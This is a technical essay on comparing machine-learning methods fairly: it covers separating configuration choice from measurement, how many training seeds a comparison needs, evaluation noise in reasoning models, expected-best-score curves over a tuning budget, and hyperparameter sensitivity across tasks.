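A method should not be penalised just for having more hyperparameters. An extra setting with a reliable default adds no tuning work, because the user can leave it alone. An extra setting that needs searching already lowers the expected best score at a small budget, because the same trials have to cover more possibilities, so a further penalty would count the same disadvantage twice. Each method should therefore enter the comparison with a list of which settings to tune and which to fix. Choi and colleagues treat Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimisers, and SimPO with a fixed margin could be a separate entry in the same way. The group running the comparison has to choose between the versions before it sees the scores, or count the trials of both.

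Akhtar and colleagues' results show how a method's sensitivity to its hyperparameters can matter even when it wins a comparison. They drew candidates at random from each optimiser's 23 and measured how far the best one drawn fell short of the best of all 23. With one draw, the average shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With five draws, it was 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW. Muon led by only 3% to 4% on the language models at equal data. Judging by these shortfalls, a user with one run might well do better with AdamW, while a user with ten could expect most of Muon's advantage.

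The argument about well-funded users is weaker for the largest models. A company that can afford hundreds of trials on a small model may be able to afford only a few at full size, and the small model's settings may not carry over, as the Apertus team found with online DPO. Well-funded users therefore also care about how methods perform with few trials, especially at full size, where mistakes cost the most.

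The disagreement is largely about whether good settings transfer between tasks. If they do, one group can run the sweep and everyone else can use the result, so peak performance is a fair guide for most users. If the best values change with every task, each user has to tune again, and the comparison should account for that tuning. A group can test this by choosing one configuration on some tasks and running it on others, as Omi and colleagues did for offline reinforcement learning. Testing each method separately would show which ones need retuning for new tasks.

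## Choosing a configuration and confirming it on fresh seeds and data

After its sweeps, a group uses the validation scores to choose one configuration for each method. It then has to measure how good each chosen configuration is, and it can't use the same scores for this because selection bias inflates them.

### From the sweep to a reported score

A group can separate choosing from measuring in four steps, which it should apply in the same way to every method.

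1. Run the sweep and score every trial on validation data, leaving the test set alone.
2. Take the best few configurations of each method as a shortlist, the same number for each.
3. Retrain every shortlisted configuration with several seeds that the sweep did not use. Choose the one with the best average validation score over the new runs, and ignore the scores from the sweep.
4. Train the chosen configuration with a further set of new seeds, score these models once on the test set, and report the average and the spread.

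New seeds remove the luck that came from training, and the test set removes the luck from validation questions that happened to suit the winning configuration. In the earlier example with 50 trials, the two together came to 1.21 points.

The shortlist also improves the choice of configuration. Suppose all the luck in that example comes from seeds. Retraining the best five configurations three times each takes 15 runs and raises the expected search gain from 2.16 points to about 2.4, while another 15 trials in the original sweep would raise it only to about 2.25. But the group has now picked the best of five averages, so the winning average is again too high, by about 0.3 points, and the reported score has to come from yet another set of runs. The group can use the test set only once, because changing something after seeing the result and testing again turns it into a second validation set.

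Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, followed most of this procedure, though without a shortlist. Chaudhry used Qwen3-4B on a counting puzzle to compare GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which has a model write many answers and then does supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones. For the fine-tuning baseline, Chaudhry tried nine configurations on each of three sets of prompts and scored them on 100 validation problems used for nothing else. For GRPO, Chaudhry used one recipe adapted from earlier work, with no search. Chaudhry then trained each method with three seeds and tested the models on 300 new problems. Before training, Chaudhry set a rule that a gap would count only if it was more than twice the standard deviation between seeds and had the same sign on a second, harder test set.

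GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher than the baseline on the three sets of prompts, although only the baseline had been tuned. The rule also rejected an apparent effect of filtering the prompts. The baseline scored 2.7 points lower when trained on a filtered set, which exceeds the threshold of 2.1, but the sign reversed on the harder test. Scoring the same model on a different machine could change its result by up to 2.3 points. The main weakness is that the validation set has only 100 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the choice among nine configurations was rough. On the filtered prompts, the chosen learning rate was also the lowest in the grid, so an even lower one might have done better. On the mixed prompts, however, the chosen rate was inside the grid, and GRPO still led by 9.2 points.

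### Why seeds can't repair a poor search

On Gemma, LoRA scored 6.95 at the inherited learning rate and 20.32 at its best one. A hundred seeds at the inherited rate would only measure the 6.95 more precisely. Extra seeds can even make a wrong conclusion look better supported. When two identical methods were tuned with 50 and 5 trials, a 1.04-point gap remained between their winners, and with 35 new runs for each winner, that gap is nearly five standard errors from zero.

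The search also adds chance variation, since a second sweep might choose a different configuration. Ideally a group would repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) tested a substitute in which the group searches once and then varies everything else together, including the initial weights, the order of the data and the split between training and test examples. This came closer to the ideal than varying fewer things did, and it used 51 times less compute than repeating the whole procedure. The paper also recommends judging a method by the probability that it beats its rival in a single run, as well as by its average. If a method is 2 points better on average and both methods have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, it beats its rival in 68% of single-run comparisons.

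### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose that each method gets n final runs and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To pass the usual 5% significance test, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass it 80% of the time, the true gap δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)·σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

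$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For σ = 3 and a gap of 2 points, that is about 35 runs per method. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

| Standard deviation between runs | Gap of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 points | 141 | 35 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 points | 392 | 98 | 44 | 16 |

The smallest entries are a little optimistic, because the formula treats σ as known. Adding one run per method roughly corrects for this.

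*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula to its own measured σ of about 5 points and finds that detecting a 2-point gain takes 99 seeds. It says almost nobody runs that many. It also warns that σ must be the spread between independent training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions.

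The spread also differs between methods. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) trained one small model with three seeds per method. On four tests, the standard deviation was 0.9 to 1.6 points for LoRA and 1.7 to 3.1 for ART, a reinforcement learning method. ART's standard deviation on a fifth test was 7.4 points. When the spreads differ, the sum of the two variances replaces 2σ² in the formula. With standard deviations of 1.6 and 3.1 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes 24 runs per method.

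Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe fine-tuning models from three companies to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared training data and recipes using single runs, and they built five more data sets because accuracy was not rising. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was wider than every difference they had been interpreting, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

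The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, so they used 1.28 in the formula instead of 0.84. This gave about 11 seeds per method for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not run that many in either case. An 80% chance would require about 8 and 30 seeds. These numbers are rough because three runs give only an imprecise estimate of σ. The 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the smaller effect might need 11 seeds or more than 1,500.

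The low score also looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary variation. That model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Llama 2 was trained on data with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong. One seed showed no damage, one lost 11%, and the third collapsed. An average and a standard deviation describe such results badly, so a group should publish the score of every seed. If one run in three breaks, a set of three runs will include no broken run 30% of the time, compared with 2% for a set of ten.

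### A second look at reasoning models

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same trained model can score differently each time it is tested. An evaluation seed fixes those choices, as a training seed fixes the random choices in a training run. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the two kinds of seed. In its tests, one Qwen model scored 34.0, 35.1 and 35.3 on three evaluation seeds, without retraining.

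*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured evaluation noise in nine published reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters by changing one detail of the testing at a time. Much of the noise came from small test sets. AIME'24, from an American school mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

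| What changed | Largest effect on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 (40 questions) |
| Temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, using the same software for all of them and ten evaluation seeds on the smallest tests. Several of the models had started from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the ten seeds.

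| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | Verdict on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | Not significant |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | Not significant |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | Modest, mainly on AIME'24 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | Significant |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%. Light-R1, which started from a larger R1-Distill model, scored 53.0 on AIME'24 against 52.3 for its starting point, so its gain also disappeared. Supervised fine-tuning held up better. OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5 on AIME'24 against 12.3 for the model it built on.

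Some of the negative verdicts are too firm. The standard deviations are for single passes through the test, and an average of ten passes is about three times as precise. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors, which would pass an ordinary significance test. But with this many models and tests, a few leads of that size will arise by chance, and STILL-3 gained less than two points on each of the other five tests. The negative verdicts on Open-RS3 and Light-R1 are better supported, because their AIME'24 leads are half a standard error or less.

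Hochlehnert and colleagues used the ten seeds for evaluation and tested one trained model per method. Their results can show whether one published model beats another, but not whether a method would beat its rival if both were trained again. They also advise tuning the temperature separately for each model. This should be done on questions outside the test set, because tuning on the test questions reintroduces selection bias.

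Later research also repeated the training, with more encouraging results for reinforcement learning. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six mathematics tests, although they ranged from 24.2 to 26.5 on AIME'24 alone. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trains models to act as agents, reports average scores over two sets of benchmarks, with standard deviations between reinforcement learning runs of 0.8 and 1.0 points. Its developers also evaluated one model twice on every benchmark to separate evaluation noise from training noise, and found that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from evaluation. A broad average is therefore a much better basis for comparison than any single small test.

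Large gains have also held up across repeated training runs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's AIME'24 score from 14.7 to 55.3 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Chaudhry's GRPO models beat a tuned baseline on every set of prompts. The 2025 finding of little gain from reinforcement learning is best read as applying to the particular models tested, most of which had already learned to reason from a stronger model.

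### Reusing held-out questions with SIREN

A group with few unused questions may not want to split them between choosing a winner and testing it. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method that uses each question for both purposes, but never at the same time. They designed it for searches over prompts and small programs built around a fixed model.

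1. Finish the search and freeze the shortlist. From here on, use only questions that the search never saw.
2. Split these questions at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring part and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), so better candidates count for more. A smaller τ gives more of the weight to the leader.
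4. Score every candidate on the held-out part, and average these scores using the weights from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, ten in all, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of questions. Work out how much each question contributed to the final figure, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. Multiply each contribution (measured from the average) by a random number drawn from the normal curve, add them up, and repeat 2,000 times. The spread of the totals gives a confidence interval.

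Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which every candidate was equally good, with a true score of about 59.6%. One system had 3 candidates and the other had between 3 and 50, all scored on the same 500 questions.

| Candidates in the larger search | Best-of score too high by (points) | SIREN's error (points) | Larger search wins on best-of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 48% |
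| 10 | 3.1 | +0.1 | 76% |
| 50 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 94% |

The win rates match the earlier rule, which gives 50/53 (94%) for the largest search. The overstatement is about four-fifths of what the normal formula gives for independent errors, because the candidates are scored on the same questions.

In SIREN's main experiments on real models, scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is 1, so a candidate that scores 5 points more than another gets only 5% more weight. SIREN's figure is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist. That is a fair estimate for someone who picks from the shortlist almost at random, but not for someone who deploys the winner. In tests on mathematics questions after a random search, the best-of score was on average 3.06 points above SIREN's target, largely because the two figures measure different things. When Zhang and colleagues compared each figure with its own target on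 fresh questions, the average errors were almost the same, 0.22 points for the best-of score and 0.24 for SIREN.

Their proofs also assume a fixed shortlist and smooth weights. In another simulation, a version that simply picked the top candidate gave 95% intervals that contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when two candidates were nearly equal. SIREN does not rerun the search, so its intervals leave out variation in which candidates make the shortlist. For a sweep of training runs, they would also leave out variation between training seeds. SIREN could save test questions in step 4 of the procedure above, but the group would still have to retrain the winner.

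### Keeping every change that scores better

A researcher who tests one change after another on the same validation data, keeping each one that raises the score, makes a new selection at every step. Automated systems do this too. In their October 2026 analysis, Hu and Tang also ran instruction rewriting as a 20-round loop, in which a new version replaced the current one only if it scored higher. The final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unused questions when the loop selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it selected on 256.

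They also started loops from instructions that already worked well, on two tasks that involve sorting short questions into categories.

| Task | Selection questions | Gain the loop measured (points) | Gain on unused questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 questions, the loops reported large improvements and made none.

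With 16 questions, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points for a change accepted in the first round, but by 5.2 points for one that replaced an earlier winner. The errors therefore do not simply add up. Hu and Tang's explanation is that the current version already has a lucky score, so a rival needs an even luckier one to replace it. This limits the error but may also keep a mediocre version in place.

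Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help. A significance test at each step lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on TREC with two models. Choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple rule, a difference that could be chance. Hu and Tang suggest measuring the result separately, by scoring the first and the current version on 64 questions that the loop never uses. This takes a tenth as many evaluations as the 16-question loop, and it cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. In a sweep of training runs, noise from retraining would probably make these problems worse.

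### When only one or two full runs are affordable

Most groups cannot do 35 full training runs per method, and for large models even three may be too many. What should a group do if it can do only two?

Most of the budget should still go to the search, since Omi and colleagues found that the choice of configuration usually matters more than the seed until only good configurations remain. A group can then measure seed noise on a smaller model. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of language-model designs, trained each of four designs with three seeds at its smallest scale because repeats at every size would have taken too much compute. It also widened its confidence intervals by using a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, to account for having only three runs.

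A σ estimated from a small model may not hold at full size. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on speech models, reports that detecting one particular difference takes five seeds after training on 460 hours of speech and one after 960 hours. It recommends trusting only a gap larger than 2.77σ (1.96 × √2) when comparing single runs. With σ = 3, the threshold is 8.3 points, and two identical methods would differ by at least 2 points in 64% of single-run comparisons. For an average over many tests with σ = 0.4, as in the three GRPO runs above, the threshold is 1.1 points.

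A confidence interval over test questions doesn't account for variation between training runs, so it can't replace a second run. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a competition entry, compared four training set sizes with one seed. More data appeared to help, and the confidence interval for the gain from one of the size increases excluded zero. After retraining with three new seeds, the average scores for the four sizes were nearly identical, and the best size was different for each new seed.

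If the group has the compute for a few extra runs, it should repeat the configurations that its main claim depends on, using new seeds. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) ran three configurations with a second seed, and its new method led ordinary GRPO by 1.0 points with one seed and 0.7 with the other. This is modest evidence, since if the two methods were equally good, the new one would still lead on both seeds a quarter of the time. It would lead on five out of five seeds about 3% of the time.

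Runs that a group needs anyway can also serve as repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos still trust only one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of recipe, which comes from 15 separately trained models. The models also differed in other ways, but the difference was consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008). They mainly advise repeating one configuration with new seeds before starting detailed comparisons, so that the group knows which differences it can detect.

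If the gap is still below the threshold, the group can report that one trained model scored higher than another on a given test, but not yet that the method is better. A reader choosing between the two methods has good reason to take the one that needs less compute.

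## Reporting the whole sweep, and reading papers that report only the best run

Retraining the best configuration with fresh seeds gives a trustworthy score for that configuration. Readers also need to know how many trials it took to find it and what score they could expect from fewer trials. They can work out both from the scores of every trial in the sweep, which researchers already have and can publish without extra computing.

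### The expected best score at each budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed turning a finished random search into a curve that gives the expected best score for each budget n.

Suppose the search had N trials, with scores sorted upwards from v₁ to v_N. Imagine drawing n of these scores at random, where the same score can come up more than once. The highest of the n is no better than vᵢ only if every draw lands among the lowest i scores, which has probability (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the same probability for the score just below leaves the probability that vᵢ itself is the highest. The expected best score is therefore

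$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

Take two invented methods with five trials each. Method A scored 60, 61, 62, 63 and 70, and method B scored 66, 66, 67, 67 and 68. A paper that reported only the best runs would have A winning by 70 to 68. For a budget of three trials, the formula multiplies the five sorted scores by 1/125, 7/125, 19/125, 37/125 and 61/125. The results for every budget are:

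| Budget n | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

B leads clearly at small budgets, and the two are nearly equal at five trials. A catches up only because of one trial, and its other four all scored below B's worst. The curve can't show whether that trial had a good configuration or a lucky seed, so the group would still have to retrain the configuration with new seeds. If it scored about 70 again, a reader with the same task could copy the configuration and prefer A, but someone who had to tune again for a new task would be safer with B.

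The better method can also change with the budget in real sweeps. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a convolutional neural network and logistic regression on word counts, on the task of grading the sentiment of film reviews. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5% and logistic regression's was 39.8%, but logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials. Measuring the budget in time instead of trials would favor logistic regression much more, because it trained in 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. All 50 trials of logistic regression took about as long as two trials of the network.

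The same method can estimate a tuning budget that a paper didn't report. For SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Dodge and colleagues tuned four published models by random search and found how many trials each needed before its expected best score matched the published one. The simplest baseline needed 2 and the newly proposed model needed 20, which suggests that the new model's inventors had tuned it more than the baselines. This isn't proof, because an expert choosing settings by hand might need fewer trials than a random search. With larger budgets, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the ranking changed.

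### Bias, variance and the search range

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that the formula's estimates are too low on average at every budget above one trial. In the example, five draws with repetition miss A's best score of 70 about a third of the time, so the estimate falls well below 70. The shortfall grows as n approaches N. Tang and colleagues simulated sweeps of 25 trials for two networks that sort documents by topic, an LSTM and a simpler design. At budgets of 20 to 25 trials, the simpler network had the higher average estimate, although the LSTM was better.

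Their remedy is to draw without repetition. The weight on vᵢ then becomes

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

and the estimate is right on average. For A and B it gives 67.1 against 67.6 at three trials, 68.6 against 67.8 at four, and 70 against 68 at five. A now overtakes B at a budget of four, so with only five trials per method the choice of formula decides the winner.

In 2021 Dodge and colleagues replied that an estimate that is right on average can typically be further from the truth than a biased one. In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased formula varied most from one sweep to the next, and the original had the lowest average squared error. They also repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 from 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers, and compared the models at a budget equal to the sample size. Comparisons using the unbiased formula gave the wrong winner more often than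 those using the original.

At a budget of N trials, drawing without repetition uses every trial in the sweep, so the unbiased estimate is the highest score. That experiment therefore compared best-of-sweep reporting with the smoothed curve, and best-of-sweep reporting led to more mistakes. It also tested the unbiased formula at its least favourable budget. The two formulas give similar estimates when n is far below N, so a group can avoid having to choose between them by running several times as many trials as the largest budget it makes claims about.

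Chance variation between sweeps matters more than the choice of formula. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same document-classification sweeps and got contradictory answers about whether the LSTM ever beats the simpler network. Half the time, the best of 20 trials scores above the 97th percentile of all configurations. In a sweep of 25 trials, only the top score lies that high, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on a single run.

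They therefore add a confidence band. They start with upper and lower limits on the share of configurations that score below each value. Raising those limits to the power n gives limits for the best of n trials, from which they compute the band. (The bootstrap works badly here, and Tang and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 in a sweep of 50.) Lourie and colleagues suggest a rough rule for comparing two methods over a reasonable stretch of the curve. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimate, fair if each does, and strong if the bands don't overlap. With 48 trials of each model, they found strong evidence at every budget that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa.

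No band can correct for the choice of search range. Suppose A's inventors had searched a range twice as wide, and half of their trials had landed on settings that score 50. A's expected score would fall from 63.2 to 56.6 with one trial and from 66.1 to 62.6 with three, even though the method and its best configuration would be the same. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on the ranges they chose. Papers that publish such a curve therefore need to report the search ranges with it.

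### The gain from tuning each task separately

An expected-best curve measures how hard a method is to tune on one task. A researcher with many tasks also needs to know whether one setting will do for all of them. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this directly. They first rescale the scores on each task, so that 0 is the 5th percentile of everything observed there and 1 is the 95th, because raw rewards can differ a hundredfold between tasks. If Γ(e, h) is the rescaled score of setting h on task e, and there are M tasks, the sensitivity of a method is

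$$\Phi=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The left-hand term is the average score when each task gets its own best setting. The right-hand term is the best average that any single setting achieves. An invented example with two methods, P and Q, has three settings and two tasks:

| Setting | P, task 1 | P, task 2 | Q, task 1 | Q, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
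| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When tuned separately for each task, method P averages 0.9 and method Q averages 0.8. With one setting for both tasks, P averages 0.6 and Q averages 0.75. Sensitivity, the drop in score between the two cases, is 0.3 for P and 0.05 for Q. P scores higher only if the user can tune for each task.

Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO and six modified versions that rescale quantities PPO uses in training. Other researchers had recommended several of these changes to make tuning easier. They ran each of the seven algorithms with 625 settings on five simulated robots, 200 times per combination, for more than 4.3 million runs in all. No change raised the tuned score while lowering the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the advantages raised both the score and the sensitivity.

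For two of the three changes, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score, so the best single-setting score, which is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, fell. A paper that tuned every task separately would have presented those two changes as improvements, but someone using one setting for every task would have been better off without them. The scores also favour unstable methods, because Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged only the successful runs of the rest. A user would therefore see more failures than the scores suggest.

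They also count how many hyperparameters need separate tuning for each task, meaning the smallest number that must change from the best common setting to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. If each hyperparameter has five candidate values, a grid search over one takes 5 trials per task, and a grid search over four takes 625. Two methods with equal sensitivity can therefore need very different numbers of trials.

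Omi and colleagues used a simpler measure in their offline reinforcement learning sweeps, the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score. For ReBRAC, the top three hyperparameters accounted for a median of 85.8% of the total, compared with 33.3% if all had mattered equally. This measure needs no extra runs, but the correlation can be near zero for a hyperparameter that matters a great deal if scores rise towards the middle of its range and then fall.

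### Scoring a single setting

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, score each algorithm only at the one hyperparameter setting that does best across all tasks. To find it, they run every setting a few times on every task and replace each score with the share of all runs on that task that did worse. They then pick the setting with the highest average over the tasks and rerun it many times.

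To test the procedure, they ran every setting of four algorithms 250 times on six small control problems, treated the results as the truth, and simulated 10,000 papers by drawing from them. Tuning separately on each task with three runs per setting gave the wrong ranking in 47% of simulated papers on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, and 54% on Cliff World, a grid with a dangerous edge. With 30 runs per setting, the error rates were still 22% and 14%. The single-setting procedure with three tuning runs gave the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 papers. It used about 1,760 processor-hours in total, compared with 2,200 for separate tuning with ten runs.

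These error rates aren't directly comparable. The single-setting papers had to rank averages over six tasks, which is easier than ranking the algorithms on one task, and each had 250 runs for its final scores. Their rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. The single-setting procedure did reveal a weakness in the algorithm DeepQ that separate tuning had hidden. It looked reliable when tuned for each task, but at its best common setting it did worse than random play on two of the six.

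Patterson and colleagues also tested a shortcut, choosing the setting on two of the six tasks and using it on all six. The rankings then depended heavily on which two tasks were chosen, even with 100 runs per setting. In a larger trial of the full procedure, they found no meaningful difference between two kinds of random exploration on 28 simulated robot tasks, although researchers had disagreed about the comparison for years.

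A low sensitivity score can mislead. A method that scores 0.2 at every setting has a sensitivity of zero, so sensitivity means little without the tuned score. It also applies only to the tasks and settings in the study, and Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could lower it by adding easy tasks on which every setting works. Nor does low sensitivity show that a good setting is easy to find. If a method needs one very precise learning rate that is the same on every task, its sensitivity would be zero, but someone tuning it for the first time would probably miss that learning rate.

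Noise has the opposite effect and increases measured sensitivity. In the earlier example with 50 configurations and nine tasks, choosing separately on each task looked 0.59 points better even though the same configuration was best everywhere. That gain would count as sensitivity, so the hyperparameters of a method with noisy training seem to transfer less well than they do. Adkins and colleagues could largely ignore this because they had 200 runs per setting, but a study with three can't.

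Rankings also depend on how a benchmark defines success, even when each method gets only one configuration. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* compared 13 optimiser entries, each using one configuration across nine tasks, by how long they took to reach a target score on each task. The winner, a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, reached the target on only six of the nine. When the organisers made every target 12% easier, an entry using Muon rose from sixth place to first.

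Reporting both numbers avoids most of these problems. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) reports both for changes to SAC, an algorithm for tasks such as controlling robots. On continuous tasks, one variant had a clearly higher peak than SAC at roughly the same sensitivity, so its score at the best common setting must have improved by about as much as its peak. Another had the second-highest peak but a higher sensitivity, so people get part of its gain only if they tune it for each task.

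### Best runs in the text, full sweep in the appendix

Most papers still lead with their best runs, which does little harm if they also report the rest. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the highest reward a model can gain for a given departure from its starting point, and compared GRPO, PPO and DPO with that limit. The main figure shows one run of each method per task, and the appendices list all the others. The table below covers the listed runs on a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, where the limit was 2.76. Its two middle columns come from applying the formula above to those runs.

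| Method | Runs | Average run | Expected best of 3 | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 2.12 |
| PPO | 13 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| DPO | 18 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.69 |

The best GRPO and PPO runs look equal, but a typical GRPO run did far better than a typical PPO run. The middle columns are only descriptive, because the GRPO and PPO settings don't form a grid and weren't drawn at random.

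The lists also show where the sweeps were too narrow. DPO's best run used the lowest learning rate and lowest β in its grid on the safety task, and the highest of both on a summarisation task with a smaller model, so a wider grid might have improved its results on either task.

Two GRPO runs on the safety task have identical listed settings but gained 2.10 and 1.91, so either the seed or some unlisted setting caused the difference, which is six times the gap between the best GRPO and PPO runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran PPO and GRPO, though not DPO, with five seeds and scored them by the area under the curve of reward against departure from the starting model. PPO won on every seed on both tasks, although GRPO had the higher peak on both. On summarisation they left PPO's two highest runs, 0.214 and 0.212, out of the main figure because the runs were noisy, and PPO's best remaining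 run was 0.187. They disclose this, so readers can see that the omission widened the gap between PPO's best run and DPO's, 0.218, from 0.004 to 0.031.

Their main conclusion is that all three methods fall well short of the limit. The evidence for this is good in GRPO's case, because its shortfall of 0.65 is almost three times the spread of its entire sweep. The size of DPO's shortfall is much less certain. A reader could not make either judgement from the main figure alone.

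### Reading a paper that reports only maxima

Most papers don't publish enough for this kind of check. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% reported the best hyperparameters, 10% the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. Those figures are old, but the recent audit of LoRA papers suggests that the problem persists. Readers can still learn a lot from whatever details are available.

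1. **Count the trials on each side.** Multiply out the grids in the appendix, and include any choice of the best checkpoint or the best setting per task. If the method with fewer trials won, extra tuning for the winner would not change the result. If the method with more trials won, go on.
2. **Find where the baseline's number came from.** It may be a new run in the same software, or a score copied from an earlier paper.
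3. **Check the edges of the ranges.** If a baseline's best value is the highest or lowest tried, its true peak may lie outside.
4. **Compare the selection metric with the reported one.** If the group chose its winners on the same questions it reports, the scores include selection bias. If it chose on something else, such as validation loss, the choice may suit one method better than another.
5. **Estimate the possible tuning bonus.** This is [m(n₁) − m(n₂)]·σ, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials, σ is the standard deviation of scores across a sweep, and m(n) is the multiplier from the normal model. If the paper gives only the highest and lowest scores of a sweep, dividing the distance between them by 2m(n) gives a rough σ.
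6. **Compare the bonus with the gap.**

Here is an invented results table from a paper proposing a new preference method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Search | Chosen learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.9 | None, score from an earlier paper | 2×10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 69.0 | 3 learning rates, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, × 2 values of β | 10⁻⁶ |
| IPO | 68.1 | 6 learning rates, 10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁵, × 8 values of β | 10⁻⁶ |
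| New method | 71.4 | 6 learning rates, 10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁵, × 8 strengths | 3×10⁻⁶ |

According to the caption, each number is the best accuracy on the 2,000 test questions. A plot in the appendix shows the new method's 48 scores, which range from 62.5 to 71.4.

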